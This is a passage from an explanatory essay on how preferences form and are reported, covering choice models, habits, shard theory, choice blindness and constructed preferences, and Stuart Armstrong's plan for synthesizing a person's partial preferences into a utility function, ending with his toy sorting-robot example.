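The first formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β = 2ka/s². Ruth's reliability, β, combines her sensitivity to value (k), the noise (s), and how much evidence she waits for (a).

Suppose reading the message is worth 2 to Ruth and leaving it is worth 1, as before, and that k = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 1, with time in seconds. The drift is 0.5, so she reads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and takes 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92 seconds on average. Here are some variations:

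| Value difference | Bound a | Chance of reading | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 s |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 5.43 s |

In practice, researchers add a few tenths of a second for seeing the options and moving the hand. In the last two rows, one person likes reading her messages a lot and decides quickly, while the other likes it only a little but is very careful. Their choices alone wouldn't distinguish them, but their response times would, which is why some researchers use response times to infer preferences.

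The model also helps explain why many neuroscientists think values have magnitudes. People take longer to choose between options they like about equally. If the brain stored only the ranking "read, then leave", it is not obvious why it would choose more slowly when the two are close in value. Sripada counts this family of models' success in predicting both choices and reaction times among the main evidence for a common currency.

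Where Ruth looks can also affect her choice. Rangel and Clithero's *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* treats attention as changing both how the brain computes values and how it compares them. In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel published the best-known version of this idea, in which people partly discount the option they aren't looking at. While Ruth looks at A, the drift rate is k(V_A − θV_B), and while she looks at B, it is k(θV_A − V_B). Krajbich and his co-authors tracked people's eyes as they chose between snacks, and a θ of about 0.3 fitted best.

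With the same values as before, the drift while Ruth looks at her phone is 0.5 × (2 − 0.3), or 0.85 towards reading. If looking at her husband counts as looking at the other option, the drift becomes 0.5 × (0.6 − 1), or −0.2. Evidence then builds towards leaving the message unread, even though she values reading it twice as much. A screen that lights up will draw her eyes and make reading more likely without changing how much she values either option.

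Armel, Rangel and Aurelie Beaumel had earlier tested whether gaze influences choice or people simply look longer at things they already want. They controlled how long people saw each food. After a longer look, people chose appealing foods more often and disliked foods less often, so gaze seems to have an effect of its own. The model also predicts this reversal, because it shrinks the value of the unattended option towards zero, which raises the value of an unpleasant option. The zero point therefore matters in this model, although it is arbitrary in a utility function.

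In 2019, Armin Thomas and colleagues looked at four choice experiments and found a link between gaze and choice in most people, but its strength varied considerably. People with a strong link tended to be worse at picking the item they had rated highest. An observer who assumed the average strength for everyone would overestimate how much some people like whatever is in front of them.

### Behaviour that no current goal supports

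Both models assume that Ruth is comparing options. Her hand moved before she had noticed the sound, so something else may have been in control. Psychologists commonly distinguish three kinds of control over behaviour:

- Pavlovian control, in which a cue triggers an inborn response, such as approaching food or freezing at a threat, whether or not the response helps.
- Habitual control, in which a situation triggers an action because the action paid off there in the past.
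- Goal-directed control, in which an action depends on what the person expects it to lead to and how much they want that now.

Wayne Hershberger's chicks are an example of the first kind. In an experiment he published in 1986, a food cup moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick ran towards it, and came closer if the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the cup. They wanted the food but couldn't stop approaching it. The three-year-olds who pointed at the larger pile of treats, and so got the smaller one, may have had a similar problem.

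Habits are harder to recognise, because a habit and a goal usually produce the same action. The standard way to tell them apart is the outcome-devaluation test:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, spoil the pellets for it, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats them.
3. Return the rat to the lever, but deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

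The third step leaves out the pellets so that the rat can't learn during it that pressing now brings something unpleasant. The rat will then press less only if it combines two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are no longer appealing. Christopher Adams found in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses did press less, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

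The evidence in people is weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised a task for three days kept working for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's practice cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits. Ruth has used her phone for several years, much longer than a laboratory experiment can train people. Even so, researchers infer a habit when behaviour doesn't change after a reward loses its value, and a person who forgot about the change or wasn't paying attention would produce the same result.

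A simple learning rule shows how a habit can persist after it stops being useful. Suppose Ruth had an on-call job where each message was worth 1 to her. Her brain stores a value for reaching for the phone, and each message moves that value a tenth of the way towards the message's actual worth. She then changes jobs, and her messages become worth 0. Her goal-directed system can use this fact the same day. But she keeps reaching for the phone out of habit while the stored value falls from 1 to 0.9 after one message, to about 0.35 after ten, and to about 0.12 after twenty.

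An assistant that counted those movements as evidence of what she wants now would be wrong. It could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that people endorse all behaviour that passes the devaluation test. An addict who walks across town to a dealer, but would stay at home if the dealer had nothing to sell, is pursuing a goal that the addict may not endorse.

Researchers disagree about how much habits still depend on value. Sripada discusses the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who argue that some ways of selecting an action don't use value at all. They point to policy-gradient algorithms, in which each action has a weight that determines how often the agent takes it. After every round, the algorithm raises the weights of actions that led to more reward and lowers the others. An agent that learns rock, paper, scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time,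 but its weights don't represent how good each move is.

Sripada replies that the total reward, which determines how far each weight moves, is itself a common currency. It adds up food, safety and everything else on one scale, but during learning rather than at the moment of decision. This is a convincing account of where habits come from, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read Ruth's preferences from her brain. If her reach for the phone depends on such weights, the value signal occurred years ago, while she was learning, and at dinner there is only a tendency to move.

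The systems can also disagree. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a policy-gradient system favours B but assigns no values, so their outputs can't be compared directly. Sripada proposes that the brain values the *systems* themselves, based on how accurate each has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes, and then follows the better one. Experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman support this. People planned more when correct answers earned more, but only in tasks where planning improved their answers. If they had followed a fixed rule of thinking harder when the stakes are high, they would have planned more in the other tasks too.

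This gives Ruth's reach a sort of justification, because letting the habit run most evenings may be a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't mean the message is worth reading. Sripada describes two ways the brain might choose between the systems. Both may produce an answer and the brain then picks one, or the brain may pick a system first and run only that one. He thinks it is still unclear which of these happens where. If the second is right, then on an evening when habit wins, Ruth's brain may never form the opposing judgement, in which case there is no such proto-preference for a scan to find.

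### How reinforcement learning could build the layers

Reinforcement learning may also explain where the higher layers come from. Sotala distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what the brain counts as good at the moment it happens, such as sweetness or relief from pain. The value of a situation is the reward the brain expects to follow from it. To learn efficiently, an organism has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, and in Sotala's account these groups become concepts. He cites a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, screens that looked different but had about the same value ended up close together in the program's internal representation.

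On this account, human values are concepts that cover situations that rewarded a person before, and the person has come to value these concepts for their own sake. Sotala proposes that the brain stores at least part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept. The feeling spreads to associated situations, much as value does in a learning program. Someone attacked by a stranger on a certain street may become afraid at the thought of walking there. A person who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any conversation that might end in an invitation to one.

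Sotala questions how far affect can serve as the measure of value. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that "wanting" something and "liking" it depend on separate brain processes, so an experimenter can suppress either without the other. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, that the brain may have several learning systems, and that the theory is too vague to make new predictions. The evidence on habits bears on the first two of these gaps.

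Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out on LessWrong in 2022, requires less agreement among the parts. A shard is a piece of learned computation that becomes active in contexts similar to those in which past rewards strengthened it. When a baby gets a sip of juice, the reward strengthens whatever computation led to the sip. At first that might only be a tendency to grab a pouch within reach. As the baby learns more about the world, the same shard can favour plans, such as crawling to the kitchen. An adult has many shards, and each pushes for or against the plans relevant to it.

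In shard theory, reward shapes what people want without being what they want. A reader made essentially the same argument against Worley, using the example of heroin. Shard theory adds that people refuse the drug because their existing shards, which concern things like family and work, push against a plan that would end in addiction.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, gives a single signal a much larger role. In a series of posts from 2023, he uses "valence" for a number that the brain attaches to whatever a person is thinking. It is a control signal and not the same as pleasure. If the valence is positive, the brain keeps the thought and carries out any action in it, and if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. Most of the brain learns from experience what valence to expect, while older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply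 inborn reactions and can overrule those guesses. The valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. When Ruth thinks of reading the message, the friend who might have written it raises the total and her husband's face lowers it.

All three accounts partly agree with the hierarchical picture, since they put inborn reward at the bottom and learned values above it. Above that level, they have less hierarchy than Worley's account and don't need a special layer that judges other judgements to explain Ruth's wish at bedtime. For Byrnes, "read the message" and "be someone who reads messages at dinner" are just two thoughts, and one can have positive valence while the other has negative. Sotala similarly treats an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about the concept of being a drug user. This fits Armstrong's view that preferences and meta-preferences are the same type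 of thing.

The three accounts differ over what an observer should look for. Sotala proposes a map of concepts and the feelings attached to them. He suggests that an AI system could first find out what rewards a person, then draw up the map and use it to rank outcomes. Under shard theory, such a map may not exist, because which values are active depends on the context. An observer would have to learn the contexts too. In Byrnes's account, an observer could read a signal, but it concerns only one thought at a time, and the person may never have had the thought the observer wants to know about.

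Some experiments on rats help to distinguish these theories. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it, but they begin to want it when researchers deprive them of salt. Sotala notes that the wanting appears before they have tasted salt in that condition, so no past reward can have taught it to them. On Byrnes's account, the older circuits can register that the body needs salt and change their response to a cue that predicts it. Sotala also takes the result as support for his view, because the brain seems to recompute the feeling from the body's state. The result is harder for shard theory to explain, because its main mechanism is past reinforcement. A defender could add an inborn response to the expected taste, but then that response would explain the result instead of reinforcement.

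Losing a source of reward would be another test. Some people permanently lose their sense of smell, and with it most of the pleasure of food. Sotala expects values that have become intrinsic to survive this, and instrumental ones to fade. Shard theory suggests that a love of cooking could last as long as nothing trained it away. Byrnes's model suggests that it would weaken as repeated disappointing meals corrected the brain's guesses, unless cooking for friends was rewarding in its own right. But none of these theories specifies how fast the change should be, so a cook who slowly lost interest over several years would fit all of them.

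## How a choice becomes a reported preference

When Ruth's husband asked why she had looked at her phone, she said it might have been the babysitter. How much an observer can learn from that answer depends on where it came from. On the read-out hypothesis, her brain already ranked missing the babysitter as worse than interrupting dinner, and she reported that ranking. On the construction hypothesis, she had no such ranking until he asked, and then she built one from whatever came to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. On the interpretation hypothesis, she inferred that she must have been worried because she had reached for a phone while a babysitter was looking after the children, much as a stranger would have.

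Economists traditionally assume something like read-out, and a newer school assumes construction. According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take a middle position, on which people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them. The hypotheses predict different results in four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | Read-out | Construction | Interpretation |
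|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one ranking in two ways | The answers agree, apart from random slips | The ranking can depend on the question | The second answer follows what the person remembers of the first |
| Mention an irrelevant number first | No effect | The number affects the answer | The first answer affects later ones |
| Secretly swap what someone chose | The person objects | The person may build a case for either option | The person explains the swapped choice |
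| Have someone choose, then ask again | The ranking stays the same | It may change while the person decides | The chosen option gains because the person chose it |

### Choosing and pricing gambles

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran the classic test of the first kind in 1971, using pairs of gambles worth about the same on average. In each pair, the P-bet offers a good chance of a small prize, and the $-bet offers a poor chance of a large one. In an example from *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, the P-bet is a 28 in 36 chance of $10 and the $-bet is a 3 in 36 chance of $100, so the average payouts are $7.78 and $8.33. When people can play only one of the two, most choose the P-bet. But when they have to name a selling price for each, most set a higher price for the $-bet. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students, 127 priced the $-bet higher in every pair in which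 they had chosen the P-bet.

Someone who reads both answers off a single ranking shouldn't reverse their preference, because the ranking ought to be the same however the researcher asks for it. Economists call that requirement procedure invariance. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* notes that reversals can occur more than half the time with specially designed pairs of bets. Random slips are an unlikely explanation, since most of the reversals go the same way. Carelessness is also unlikely, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

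*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (2024) tested whether people reverse their preferences because they lose sight of one gamble while pricing the other. If so, making the gambles easier to compare should have reduced reversals, but it didn't. Reversals also occur with delayed payments. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose a smaller, sooner payment over a larger, later one 74% of the time, but bid more for the smaller one only 31% of the time. With losses, the pattern was the opposite.

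*Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* links the reversals to changes in which features of a gamble people attend to. Asking people to price a gamble may draw their attention to the prize, while asking them to choose between gambles draws more of it to the odds. This is good evidence against a stored ranking of the two gambles, but it is no evidence against a stored liking for money or for good odds. Presumably the same people would prefer $100 to $10 at equal odds whichever question they were asked.

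### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might decide a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

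To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know what keyboards cost, Ariely and colleagues used a high-pitched scream, which has no market price. They had 132 people listen to it for half a minute, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Nine rounds of pricing didn't close the gap. But the prices rose consistently with the length of the noise, from 28 cents for ten seconds to 66 cents for a minute.

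A version with 90 students and longer noises measured the price students asked separately from how much they disliked the noise. Students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Afterwards they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their social security numbers had no detectable effect on that ranking. So these students seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was, but not how many dollars that was worth.

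Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If a woman would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, that range doesn't determine whether she buys it at $25. If she does buy it, she has a precedent, and a better wine must be worth more than $25 to her. The order in which students priced the noises had the predicted effect. Those who priced the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, while those who had already priced two shorter ones asked for $7.15.

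People's first answers also continued to influence their prices after they heard new suggestions. Another 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested price. Students whose suggested prices rose from 10 cents to 90 asked for 45 cents to hear the last noise, while those whose suggested prices fell from 90 cents to 10 asked for 63. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that some people can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

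The size of these effects is in doubt. *Replicating anchoring effects* (Collins, 2016) describes how Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the social security procedure and found only very weak effects. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. The effect was larger when the suggested number wasn't random, so some people may have reasonably treated the number as a hint. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated an anchoring experiment that had reported a 31% increase in bids, using a design much better able to detect a real effect. They found a 3.4% increase, with a margin of error that included zero.

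A threefold difference in the price of a keyboard therefore seems to exaggerate the effect. If the true effect is only a few per cent, it could be consistent with a read-out hypothesis that allows for a little error, and preference reversals are better evidence that people construct their answers.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time. Some people justified their choice with features that only the face in their hand had, while others mentioned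 features of the face they had originally chosen.

This effect, called choice blindness, favours the interpretation hypothesis because people's explanations follow what they believe they chose. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference in how certain, specific and emotional people's reasons were for real and swapped choices. Since people invent reasons for the swapped choices, they may also be inventing their reasons for the real ones.

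But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between two colour photographs on a screen in each of 30 rounds, and swapped the choice in eight of them. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 92% of the swaps either at the time or afterwards. On average, they wrongly picked fewer than one pair each, so they weren't reaching that figure by guessing many pairs.

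The participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary rounds, including swaps they didn't object to. This suggests that they noticed the swaps, though wider pupils don't prove that they noticed consciously. The ten people who never objected during the experiment all said afterwards that they had noticed. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the procedure, and eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

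Grassi and colleagues call this "conclusive evidence" of unreported detection. That seems about right for their own procedure, though they had only 16 usable pupil recordings from swaps that people missed altogether. It is less clear how far the result applies to the original card trick, where people had to doubt their own eyes to object. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white faces, as in the earlier studies, and again detected swaps without reporting them.

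An earlier study also suggests that the original judgement survives. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points out of ten. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them about the changes and asked for the original ratings, the participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

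The reasons people give are weaker evidence of their preferences than their choices are. Eight people in Tübingen gave fluent explanations for pictures they knew they had rejected. Ruth's remark about the babysitter may have no better basis, even if she has a stable preference about interrupting dinner.

### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may also change how much a person likes it. Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, a pattern called the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is that rejecting something attractive causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, which people reduce by adjusting their preferences.

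In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ruth's stable liking for one album is 8 and for another is 6, but each rating she gives is randomly a point too high or too low. If she first rates both albums 7, she has underrated the one she likes more and overrated the other. She then chooses the one she likes more, which reveals a difference that her first ratings hid. Her second ratings will average 8 and 6, so the chosen album appears to gain a point and the rejected one to lose a point.

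To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The items they later chose had already risen between the two ratings. In the first experiment, the change was no larger for participants who chose between the two ratings. In the second, which made the choice matter more, it was somewhat larger for them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and reproduced even the finding that hard choices produce more spreading than easy ones, which researchers had taken as a sign of dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. The proof holds only in a more limited form, but the experiments and the simulation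 do not depend on it.

Researchers have since looked for choices that can't reveal any existing preference. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, but the screen had actually shown strings of nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, and ratings didn't change when a computer made the choice. The interpretation hypothesis predicts this result, but Izuma and Murayama point out that it was significant only by a lenient test.

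Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) covered 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average of 0.40. The effect seems to be real, though smaller than psychologists had believed for fifty years.

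Choosing something may not be enough to make people prefer it. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) paired a lottery with another that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that chance decided who would pick the first lottery and who would reject it. Everyone then chose between that lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The experiment repeated this for eight lotteries, with real money. Among the 586 people in the analysis, those who had picked the original lotteries chose them again an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

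This doesn't contradict the pooled result, because people can choose the better of two such lotteries without weighing anything. But when they compare two similar holidays, they may discover reasons for and against each one as they think. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026) describes spreading as especially strong when two options have similar values or when people are unsure of those values. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) found that the best account of a series of choices was that each decision raised the value of the chosen item and lowered that of the other. Some brain-imaging studies also suggest that preferences change during a decision rather than after it. This evidence fits construction better than interpretation, although Sharot's holiday results are hard to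 explain without some interpretation.

### Chater's case against hidden preferences

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at the University of Warwick, argues in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that there are no hidden preferences beneath the report. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If people acted on an inner store of beliefs and preferences, they should be able to explain themselves consistently. When someone presses them, their explanations turn out to be full of gaps and contradictions.
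2. The feeling of having such a store isn't evidence for it. Readers feel that they see a whole page of text, yet in eye-tracking experiments they fail to notice when a computer replaces everything outside a small window around their gaze with x's. The brain fetches detail when they look for it, and Chater thinks it produces preferences in the same way, when a question calls for them.
3. The brain can work on only one such problem at a time, so no unconscious thoughts or wishes are developing in the background.
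4. Choice blindness and similar experiments catch people making up their motives.
5. People seem to have stable characters because they remember how they improvised before and improvise in a similar way again.

If he is right, Ruth's brain contains no real preference about phones for an AI system to find.

The first premise is weaker support than it seems, because most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, yet something in their brains does it reliably. The comparison with reading is better, but it also helps the other side. A reader doesn't have the whole page in her head, but the page is there and determines what she will see when she moves her eyes. Something equally stable could determine what Ruth will say when her husband asks.

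Brain recordings challenge the third premise, because responses to food and drink reflected preferences even in people and rats that weren't choosing. Chater could answer, perhaps rightly, that a response to a food isn't a thought about it, but a hierarchical account puts such responses in its lower layers. The Tübingen results weaken the fourth premise, since many participants who went along with a swap knew what they had chosen.

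His explanation of stability accounts well for the students whose first price for a noise shaped their later ones. It works less well for the ranking of annoyances, which the suggested prices didn't change, and it can't explain the untaught craving of salt-deprived rats. The lottery experiment is also hard for it to explain. In one pair, 72% of one group and 71% of the other chose the original lottery, and in another pair, 97% and 98% did. These group averages don't show that each person would choose the same way twice. Still, if several hundred people get such regular results by improvising, they must be improvising from similar materials.

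Chater doesn't deny that people improvise from their memories, bodies and habits. His argument is strong against the idea that the brain stores a finished ranking of every option, but much weaker against the idea that people build rankings from stable components.

### Constraining a preference without containing it

If reports are read-outs, the whole hierarchy exists, from the first signals to the full preference, and Ruth's answers are imperfect measurements of it. That may be nearly true of familiar comparisons, such as coffee against tea. If reports are constructed, the lower layers exist as ingredients, but there is no finished ranking at the top. Armstrong's version fits this well, because his partial preferences are passing judgements and don't require a stored ranking. If reports are interpretations, whatever produced the behaviour still exists, but the report isn't linked to it,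 so an observer would learn little about what moved Ruth's hand by asking her. Worley's later view, that preferences are patterns in decisions, allows for this.

If construction is even partly right, a lower layer can constrain a preference without containing it. Suppose Ruth's husband asks where she would like her phone at dinner. It could lie in the hall, or on the table, or she could set it to let only the babysitter through. Her brain scores each option from 0 to 10 for quiet and for being reachable, and these invented scores never change. The value of an option is

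w × quiet + (1 − w) × reachable

where w is the weight she gives to quiet at that moment. After a good conversation w might be 0.7. If he has just mentioned a house fire, it might be 0.4.

| Option | Quiet | Reachable | Value when w = 0.7 | Value when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babysitter only | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| In the hall | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| On the table | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

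Ruth will rank "babysitter only" first in either mood. Her scores and the limits on w already determine that preference, so an observer who knew them could report it before she had ever considered the question. They don't determine how she ranks the hall and the table, whose order reverses at w = 0.5. A more accurate scan of the scores wouldn't reveal that ranking, because it doesn't exist until something sets w.

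The gambles may work the same way, with odds and prizes in place of quiet and reachability. Ruth may also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it. If she says "the hall" when her husband asks after a good conversation, she may say it again next week, even if he has just been talking about a fire.

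## Combining partial preferences into a full one

Ruth had no settled weight w for quiet before her husband asked where she would like the phone. An assistant that must place the phone while she is out of the room has to choose w for her. Armstrong's plan, preference synthesis, would do this for everything a person cares about by combining many partial preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function. He published it in 2019 as a research agenda, v0.9. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the agenda, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and the method. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that the plan would lead to a safe AI system and a 95% chance that some of its ideas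 would help other approaches.

### The procedure

The agenda's method has roughly five steps:

1. Collect the partial preferences that the person would express in answer to one-step hypotheticals, with a weight for how strongly they hold each one.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Armstrong calls the result "full" because it ranks every world, although it ranks them in only one respect.
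3. Put these rankings on a common scale and combine them according to their weights.
4. Let the person's meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, then combine again.
5. Let preferences about the synthesis itself change the method. A philosopher, for example, might want simple principles to count for more.

Armstrong doesn't think contradictions between partial preferences are a serious obstacle, because a compromise is nearly always available. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies can do charity work and play violent games online. Armstrong also tries to separate what people value from what they wrongly believe. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the synthesis includes his desire for happiness and respect. An AI system that correctly predicted the relationship would bring him neither would steer him away from it. The synthesis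 doesn't improve people's values, so a bigot's utility function will still be bigoted.

Real people's preferences are far from a utility function, and Armstrong doesn't especially admire utility functions. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wants a result that won't drift in a direction nobody can control, and that pressure towards consistency will push any other form of preference towards a utility function anyway. One reader of the agenda was unconvinced, giving the example of a robot that lets people correct it. That is a property of how the robot makes decisions, whereas a utility function scores states of the world. Translating one into the other takes several steps, each of which can introduce errors.

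Step 4 usually changes weights without deleting anything. If Ruth mildly wishes she didn't enjoy her messages, the synthesis gives the enjoyment less weight, but strong enjoyment would survive. Armstrong explained this to the Future of Life Institute by contrasting his method with reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their preferences until their preferences and meta-preferences all agree. The easiest way to reach that state is to want very little. He thinks the risk of losing something valuable is much larger than any benefit from elegance. Minor preferences can also protect against mistakes in the synthesis. If someone's wishes about pain, autonomy and personal growth somehow added up to "kill everyone", their strong preference against killing everyone would weigh against that conclusion.

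### Turning a thought into numbers

To combine partial preferences, Armstrong first needed to express each one as a utility function. His July 2019 version began with preorders, which are rankings that can leave some options uncompared. For example, if the partial preference is that more smiling people make a better world, worlds that differ only in the number of smiles form a chain, and worlds with different backgrounds belong to separate chains. A chain with n links between its worlds gets the utilities −n, −n + 2, and so on up to n. A chain of four worlds therefore gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. A world that the preference doesn't cover gets 0. If a ranking is circular, like the one of Australia's cities, every world in the circle gets the same utility.

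A reader asked why a preorder should split into chains. If one world is better than two others that the preorder doesn't compare with each other, the result is a fork. Armstrong answered that sensible partial preferences do form chains, and that he had a more general procedure for those that don't, which keeps the gaps between neighbouring worlds as even as possible.

The reader objected to the word "sensible". Suppose someone prefers more social connection when everyone has food, water and shelter, and prefers a country with a good safety net when they are in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different worlds, so they form two chains. The formula centres each chain on zero, so worlds of plenty score no higher on average than worlds of poverty. Armstrong replied that a third preference, that poverty is worse than having enough, would correct this. That works only if the synthesis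 collects the third preference, and someone who finds it too obvious to think about may never supply it.

Another reader found that the answer could depend on how finely the worlds are divided. In the chains A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z, D gets 3 and Z gets 2, so D is better. But if we add two copies of X that differ from it by the position of one atom, and rank them just below it, the second chain has five worlds and Z rises to 4, which makes it better than D. Armstrong said that all comparisons within one partial preference are meant to be equally strong, so a weak preference about an atom would count as a separate partial preference with a tiny weight. This prevents the problem as long as the system can identify which comparisons belong to the same thought.

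Armstrong later marked the preorder version as obsolete and directed readers to the newer version in *Toy model piece #4*, which uses a one-to-one map from each world to a slightly worse one. Such a map can't produce forks, because each world has at most one world directly above it and one directly below. Every world it covers is in a chain or a loop, and the worlds in a loop are equally good.

The next post in the series, *Toy model piece #5*, dropped his original method of combining preferences by adding up their utilities. Suppose someone has five partial preferences of equal weight: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Each preference adds half a point to the preferred option and subtracts half a point from the other. A and B both end up with 1 point, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. Adding an equal preference for B over F would put B ahead.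 The method works like a chess league that ranks players by wins minus losses and ignores who they played, so B gains by having more weak opponents.

The replacement treats a preference's weight as the gap that should separate two outcomes, and looks for the utilities that come closest to all the gaps at once. If a preference of weight w ranks H above G, any set of utilities U incurs the penalty

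w · (w − (U(H) − U(G)))²

When a preference makes several comparisons, the rule averages the squared differences before multiplying by w. The best utilities are those with the smallest total penalty, which Armstrong calls the energy. The weight appears twice because it is both the size of the gap and the importance of getting it right. Someone could care a great deal about a small gap, but Armstrong thinks people usually care more about larger ones.

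With B fixed at 0, the five preferences now give A = ⅔, C = −⅔, and D = E = −1. A is above B, as it should be. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by going through B and the gap of 1 implied by comparing them directly. The method also puts C above D, although the five preferences connect them only through B.

### The robot and the conveyor belt

Armstrong put these pieces together in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which he published in October 2019. He had looked for a real machine-learning agent with overlapping, slightly contradictory models and hadn't found a suitable one, so he invented a robot. It works for 1,000 time steps in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins, and sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes). These are its partial preferences:

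| What the robot prefers | Weight for a rube | Weight for a blegg |
|---|---|---|
| The right bin to the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The right bin to the floor | 12 | 9 |
| The floor to the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The floor to the conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
| Any place on the belt to the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

The weights for rubes don't fit together. Going from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the right bin is worth 12 + 12 = 24, but going there directly is worth 20. If a rube on the floor is worth 0, one in the right bin is worth x, and one in the wrong bin is worth −x, the total penalty is

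20(20 − 2x)² + 2 · 12(12 − x)²

which is smallest when x is about 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. Suppose that the robot has time to sort either five rubes or six bleggs, and the others will stay on the floor. The rubes are worth 52.3 and the bleggs 51.6, so it sorts the rubes.

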